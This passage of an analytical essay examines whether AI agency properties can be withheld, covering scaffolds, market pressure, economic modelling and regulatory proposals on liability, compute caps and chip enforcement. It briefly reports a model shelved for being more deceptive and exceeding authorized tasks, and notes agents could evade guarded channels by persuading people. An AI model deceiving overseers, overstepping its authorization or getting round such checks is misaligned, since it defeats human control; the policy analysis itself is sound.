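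The two papers are compatible. Gringras shows that a loop barely changes a model's average answers to the same written questions, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider what a model does when it has tools and no written question to answer. Finding no planning or power-seeking in a bare model is therefore weak evidence about an agent built from it, so the agent needs testing too. Gringras also recommends testing each configuration separately, but a developer can't test scaffolds that its customers haven't written yet.

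### What a scaffold can supply by itself

A scaffold can supply some properties to almost any model, and others only to a model that nearly has them already.

| Property | What the scaffold adds | What the model must already be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Permission to act without approval | Nothing more |
| Memory | Files and a way to search them | Make use of notes |
| Persistence | A loop and an instruction to continue | Recognize unfinished work |
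| Affordances | Tools | Write valid commands |
| Goal-directedness | Code that picks the highest-rated action | Forecast the results of actions |
| Planning | A search through possible steps | Propose workable steps and notice mistakes |
| Strategic awareness | Documents about money, people and authority | Understand how they bear on a plan |

A paragraph of instructions can be enough to make a model persist. *AutoLab* (2026) found that models in a minimal scaffold tended to hand in their work too early, so it added a prompt telling them to keep improving the work and not to stop.

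Goal-directedness, planning and strategic awareness are harder to add, but mainly when the model is weak. A developer who withheld planning from a text predictor in 2023 could be fairly confident that running it in a loop would not restore it. That confidence would be misplaced for the system Bengio and colleagues hope to build, which would forecast the effects of actions better than any person. It would already have the ability that is hardest to supply with a scaffold, and a programmer could add the rest in an afternoon.

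Keeping models non-agentic while they become more capable could make the first agents built from them more dangerous. People can learn from the mistakes of weak agents if developers improve agents gradually. But if developers improve only forecasters and advisers, a short program could turn a very capable model into a very capable agent before anyone has learned from weaker ones.

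## Competitive pressure to restore the property

A company can withhold planning or autonomy from its own AI systems without keeping the property out of the world, because a competitor may build a system that has it. The usual argument that a competitor will do so has four premises:

1. Agents are more useful than tools.
2. Acting, and choosing what to learn from, also makes agents more capable.
3. Some developer will therefore build them.
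4. One developer is enough.

### Why people want agents

People usually want a result, but a tool leaves them to produce it themselves. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern gives the example of drivers, who want to reach their destination without driving, while Google Maps gives them only directions.

People also slow a system down. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if a person takes up a fraction h of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern imagines a trading program in which human oversight accounts for half of the delay, so improving the rest of the program can at most double its speed.

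The incentive to remove human review grows as the AI gets faster, because review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes of computing and ten minutes of human review. Dropping the review halves the total time. If a faster model needs only one minute of computing, dropping the review cuts the total from eleven minutes to one.

Gwern finds the same pattern in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program propose moves and picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess favors Gwern's argument, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A doctor who reviews a hospital's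 plans may know things about what the hospital should aim for that no score measures.

Carlsmith makes a similar argument about planning and strategic awareness. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error. If developers leave this work to people, they reduce the risk but give up much of what AI could do. He adds that building planners may be the most efficient approach even for tasks that don't require planning. Many useful tasks come with little training data, so developers may do best to train one general planner that learns quickly and then fine-tune it for each task.

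He also warns against his own kind of argument. People have often argued that an AI will need a certain ability to do a task because humans use that ability to do it, and he thinks such arguments have a quite poor record. In 2021, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the video game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. This is a good reason to doubt any claim that a particular job needs an agent, but a weaker reason to doubt that agents are useful in general, which requires only that some valuable jobs need one.

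### Specialized services instead of a general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most developed case against the usefulness premise. Drexler argues that customers value AI for the services it provides, such as a translated document or a spacecraft design, and that many specialized systems could provide all of them. One of those services would be developing new services, so the range could keep growing. He concludes that a single self-improving agent with broad goals would offer "no compelling value".

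Cancer research is one of his examples. Separate systems could model cells, plan experiments and compare budgets, so nobody has to tell one system to cure cancer. Patients, doctors and regulators would make the decisions that the law already reserves for them. Developers could test each system separately and have one criticize another's proposals.

Drexler also argues that strategy rarely requires decisions faster than humans can make them. He accepts that people will hand over tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile, where a second's delay can be fatal. But when a strategic decision is urgent, an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose one in seconds. People can also decide in advance, as American officials have done with a nuclear strategy that they have revised over decades and that allows for an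 immediate counterstrike.

This answer is convincing for decisions that come up once a year, but less so for a company that sets thousands of prices a day, because many small decisions can add up to a strategy that nobody chose.

Drexler and Gwern disagree less than their titles suggest. Drexler counts agents with bounded tasks, such as self-driving cars, as services, so the commercial success of an agent that books flights would not refute him, but it would still be a problem for a developer who hoped to withhold autonomy. Drexler wrote before companies began to build most of their AI services on a few large, general models. The same model now translates, programs and gives business advice, so specialization no longer keeps general planning ability out of a product. A company can still give each product narrow permissions.

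Drexler concedes that people will probably build general agents, which he considers unnecessary, unless someone actively prevents it. Many researchers want to build them, and advanced AI services would make that easier. Some customers would also have a use for one, such as a person who wants more money but has no particular service in mind. He considers agents that maximize money an especially difficult problem.

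### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Gwern's more unusual claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. One reason is that an agent can choose its own data. Suppose a system has to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a glue fails, to within 0.1 degrees. It needs roughly 1,000 tests if the temperatures are random, but ten are enough if it can choose each one, because it can test the middle of the remaining range and discard half every time. In general, narrowing the error to a fraction ε of the range takes about log₂(1/ε) chosen tests instead of about 1/ε random ones. The gain is usually smaller in less tidy problems.

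AlphaGo is a real example. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which brought it to a professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, because it could explore positions that weren't in the human games it had learned from.

YouTube's recommendation system shows both the benefit and the danger. Google's earlier system predicted the next video a user would watch. Its replacement used reinforcement learning to account for a recommendation's later effects. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system could lead users "toward a different state". Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI's training to rule out this kind of reward for changing people.

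Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes enough training for the agent to learn when not to act. It shows little about which system is better for a given budget, or about customers who would pay for a guarantee that the system will not act.

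The bigger weakness is that "acting" covers very different things. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a problem. A developer can allow these and still refuse to let the system spend money or send email. The capability premise is therefore a good reason to let systems direct their own learning, but a much weaker reason to give them wide affordances.

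Another reply is that a language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict fixed text, which involves no action, and that later training adds only a little. Prediction reportedly took about 99.9% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Companies now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so that share is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

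Even if the forklift reply is right, it does little to help the case for withholding. It implies that tools need not be much less intelligent than agents, but also that a competitor who obtains a strong predictor can turn it into an agent with little extra work.

### A tool economy and an agent economy

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, estimates how much an economy would lose by restricting itself to AI tools. It compares two extreme cases. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do the work of both on their own, and people can make more of these systems by buying more chips.

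The difference shows in the equations for total output, Y:

- Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65
- Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. L grows slowly with the population, but N can grow as fast as investment in computing allows.

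Technology improves through research, which also differs between the two worlds. Tools increase a human researcher's output by 10% to 90%, while an agent does research itself, as much as 1 to 20 people would. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing a different combination of the uncertain numbers each time.

| Scenario | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean size in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
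|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year, and its economy is 3.55 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A few simulations with explosive growth pull this average up. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0% per year, Agent World's economy is only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the simulations.

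Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of the result follows largely from the definitions. Human population limits growth in Tool World by assumption, and agents remove that limit. He also assumes that agents are safe, that they substitute perfectly for people, and that the transition causes no unemployment or political backlash. Each of these assumptions favors agents. If people and AI systems complement each other, as some studies of current AI suggest, the gap would probably be much smaller.

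Sytsma then estimates that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the output lost through 2045. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. Suppose a society values avoiding a catastrophe at 100 times its annual GDP, an invented figure that is probably too low for human extinction. Restricting AI to tools would then be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by at least 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. In the earlier illustration based on Carlsmith's estimates, withholding the property lowered it by 0.1 to 3.8 points, so the restriction might or might not be worthwhile.

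That calculation is for society as a whole. A company that sells agents collects the revenue while everyone shares the risk, so it may want to build them even when society would be better off without them. A country has a similar incentive if it expects its rivals to share the harm from any disaster but not the economic growth. Sytsma's model has no competing countries, so it leaves out this pressure.

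### What companies have sold and what they have held back

The market has so far moved toward agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* explains that AI companies make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month in December. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's competing agent in a month and a half.

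These products are good evidence that people want systems with autonomy and affordances. However, people might set up accounts without using them regularly, or let an agent order groceries but not manage a pension. The sales figures also don't show demand for systems with long-term objectives of their own, which matter more to Carlsmith's argument about power.

Data on how users' permissions change with experience would be more informative. A company could compare how many actions people let an agent take without approval, and how often they interrupt it, in their first week and after six months. Gwern expects people to check a system less as they come to trust it. If experienced users approve fewer steps and also interrupt less, he is probably right. If they interrupt more, they may have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, which is not necessarily worse oversight.

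Companies have also held systems back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, shortly before its planned release, because it fell short in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

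These decisions show that companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety, even in a race. But neither company withheld an agency property, because a delayed agent has the same goals and autonomy when it is released. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which also works as an agent. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

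A six-week delay also costs a company much less than never selling agents, because the company loses only about six weeks of sales rather than the whole market permanently. The loss from never selling agents also grows as competitors' agents improve. A company's willingness to accept a delay is therefore weak evidence that it would withhold autonomy for years.

### Whether one developer is enough

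A single developer can restore a withheld property, but it is much less clear whether that would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Drexler expects powerful AI services to exist before general agents, and people could use those services for defense. The defenders could have far more computing power, better intelligence about threats and more time to prepare. Carlsmith also expects strategic planners to arrive in a world full of other AI systems, some of which may help control them.

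The same services could help the attacker, since stronger tools make the first agents built from them more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* therefore suggests that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools. That would make sense if agents were inevitable and people could learn from the weak ones. But if people could hold off building agents for even ten years, speeding up that work would give up the delay.

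Gwern thinks there will always be pressure to adopt agents, but he allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" their adoption. Whether some developer will build agents therefore depends on what that developer stands to gain and lose.

### When restraint is stable

Suppose several developers have agreed not to build agents. One of them would gain g by breaking the agreement in secret. With probability p, the others or a regulator find out and impose a penalty F. If the developer cares only about its expected profit, it keeps the agreement when

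p × F > g, or p > g / F.

If a party gains 20 by breaking the agreement and the penalty is 100, the probability of detection must exceed 20% to deter it. If better technology raises the gain to 60, the probability must exceed 60%. If the gain exceeds the penalty, even certain detection will not deter a violation.

The gain also depends on what other developers do. The table shows one developer's profit, in invented units, when it has a single rival.

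| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 50 | 10 |
| Break it, ignoring penalties | 70 | 40 |
| Break it, with a 25% chance of a penalty of 100 | 45 | 15 |

With the penalty, a developer does better to keep the agreement if its rival does, since 50 is more than 45. But if the rival breaks it, the developer does better to break it too, since 15 is more than 10. The same rules can therefore lead to either lasting restraint or a race, depending on what each side expects of the other. One developer that breaks the agreement can thus lead a whole industry to restore a property, even if its own agent does no harm. The chance of detection would have to exceed 30% to make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

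Fear of a catastrophe can act as an additional penalty that requires no inspector, but it does little to restrain the developers who worry least about safety.

### Aguirre's proposals to keep the properties apart

Aguirre wants governments to prevent any one system from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. His proposals affect all three terms of the inequality: the gain, the penalty and the chance of detection.

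He would raise the penalty through liability. A developer whose system combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if no one proved the developer was at fault. Everyone responsible for the system would share this liability, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it could guarantee control over the system. Self-driving cars, for example, are autonomous but narrow, so existing rules would still apply to them.

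This would also reduce the gain from building an agent, because a company that sold a passive tool would face fewer lawsuits and probably pay less for insurance. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a start-up worth $100 million caused $100 billion in damage, it could pay for only a thousandth of it. Shared liability helps by giving larger partners a reason to refuse to do business with such a company, and the threat of prison doesn't depend on a company's assets. Neither could be enforced after a catastrophe that left no working courts. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, and wants licensing and safety standards to follow. He would also let judges halt dangerous work before it does harm.

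His proposals for detection rely mainly on computing power. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and only a handful of companies can make them. He would start with these limits:

- 10^27 operations for the total computation that goes into a model's output
- 10^20 operations per second for running a model

The chips could help enforce the limits. A chip can carry a secret cryptographic key that lets it sign messages, and a regulator can estimate the chip's location from how quickly it replies. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometers away. A chip could also refuse to connect to unapproved chips, or stop working unless the regulator regularly renewed its permission.

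For very large training runs, the chance of detection could well exceed 20%, because data centers are hard to hide and the supply chain is narrow. Detection would also work across borders if the United States and China both agreed to the limits, as Aguirre hopes. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as the computing power needed for a given performance falls. If that requirement fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, as in a study of image recognition that he cites, after five years a developer could match today's 10^27-operation model with about 10^25 operations, since 2.5^5 is roughly 100. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and would end up inspecting many more and much smaller data centers.

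Capping operations per second also limits capability rather than autonomy. A chip performs the same calculations whether a person reads the answer or a program carries it out. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 operations per second corresponds to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so his speed limit would allow about 100,000 of them. The limit might hold back a superintelligence, but an ordinary agent that sends emails and moves money needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

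An inspector checking autonomy has to look at how a customer uses the model, which is where the proposals are weakest. A developer could honestly register a model as passive, and a customer could then put it in a scaffold that acts without approval. Records of human approval would help only if people checked what they approved. Gwern saw signs that a shortage of pilots and operational pressure in the US military's drone program were leading human overseers to approve decisions without checking them.

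Aguirre suggests making a model itself less autonomous, for example by training it with a limited ability to plan or by building an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. He also proposes proving mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that a person can always shut it down. Engineers can do this for short programs, and AI that writes proofs may extend it to much larger ones. But a proof about the developer's copy would not cover a stolen copy that somebody had fine-tuned.

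Regulators might do better to check affordances. A bank can require its customers to confirm large payments in person, and a laboratory that makes DNA to order can ask who is responsible for the order. These checks apply to every agent, regardless of who built it or what its developer claimed. But they cover only guarded channels, and an agent can get around them by persuading people to act for it.

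The harder a violation is to detect, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If inspectors caught 50% of developers who exceeded a computing limit, a penalty above 40 would deter a developer who stood to gain 20. If they caught only 5% of those who secretly let a "passive" system act, the penalty for the same gain would have to exceed 400, which may be more than the developer is worth.
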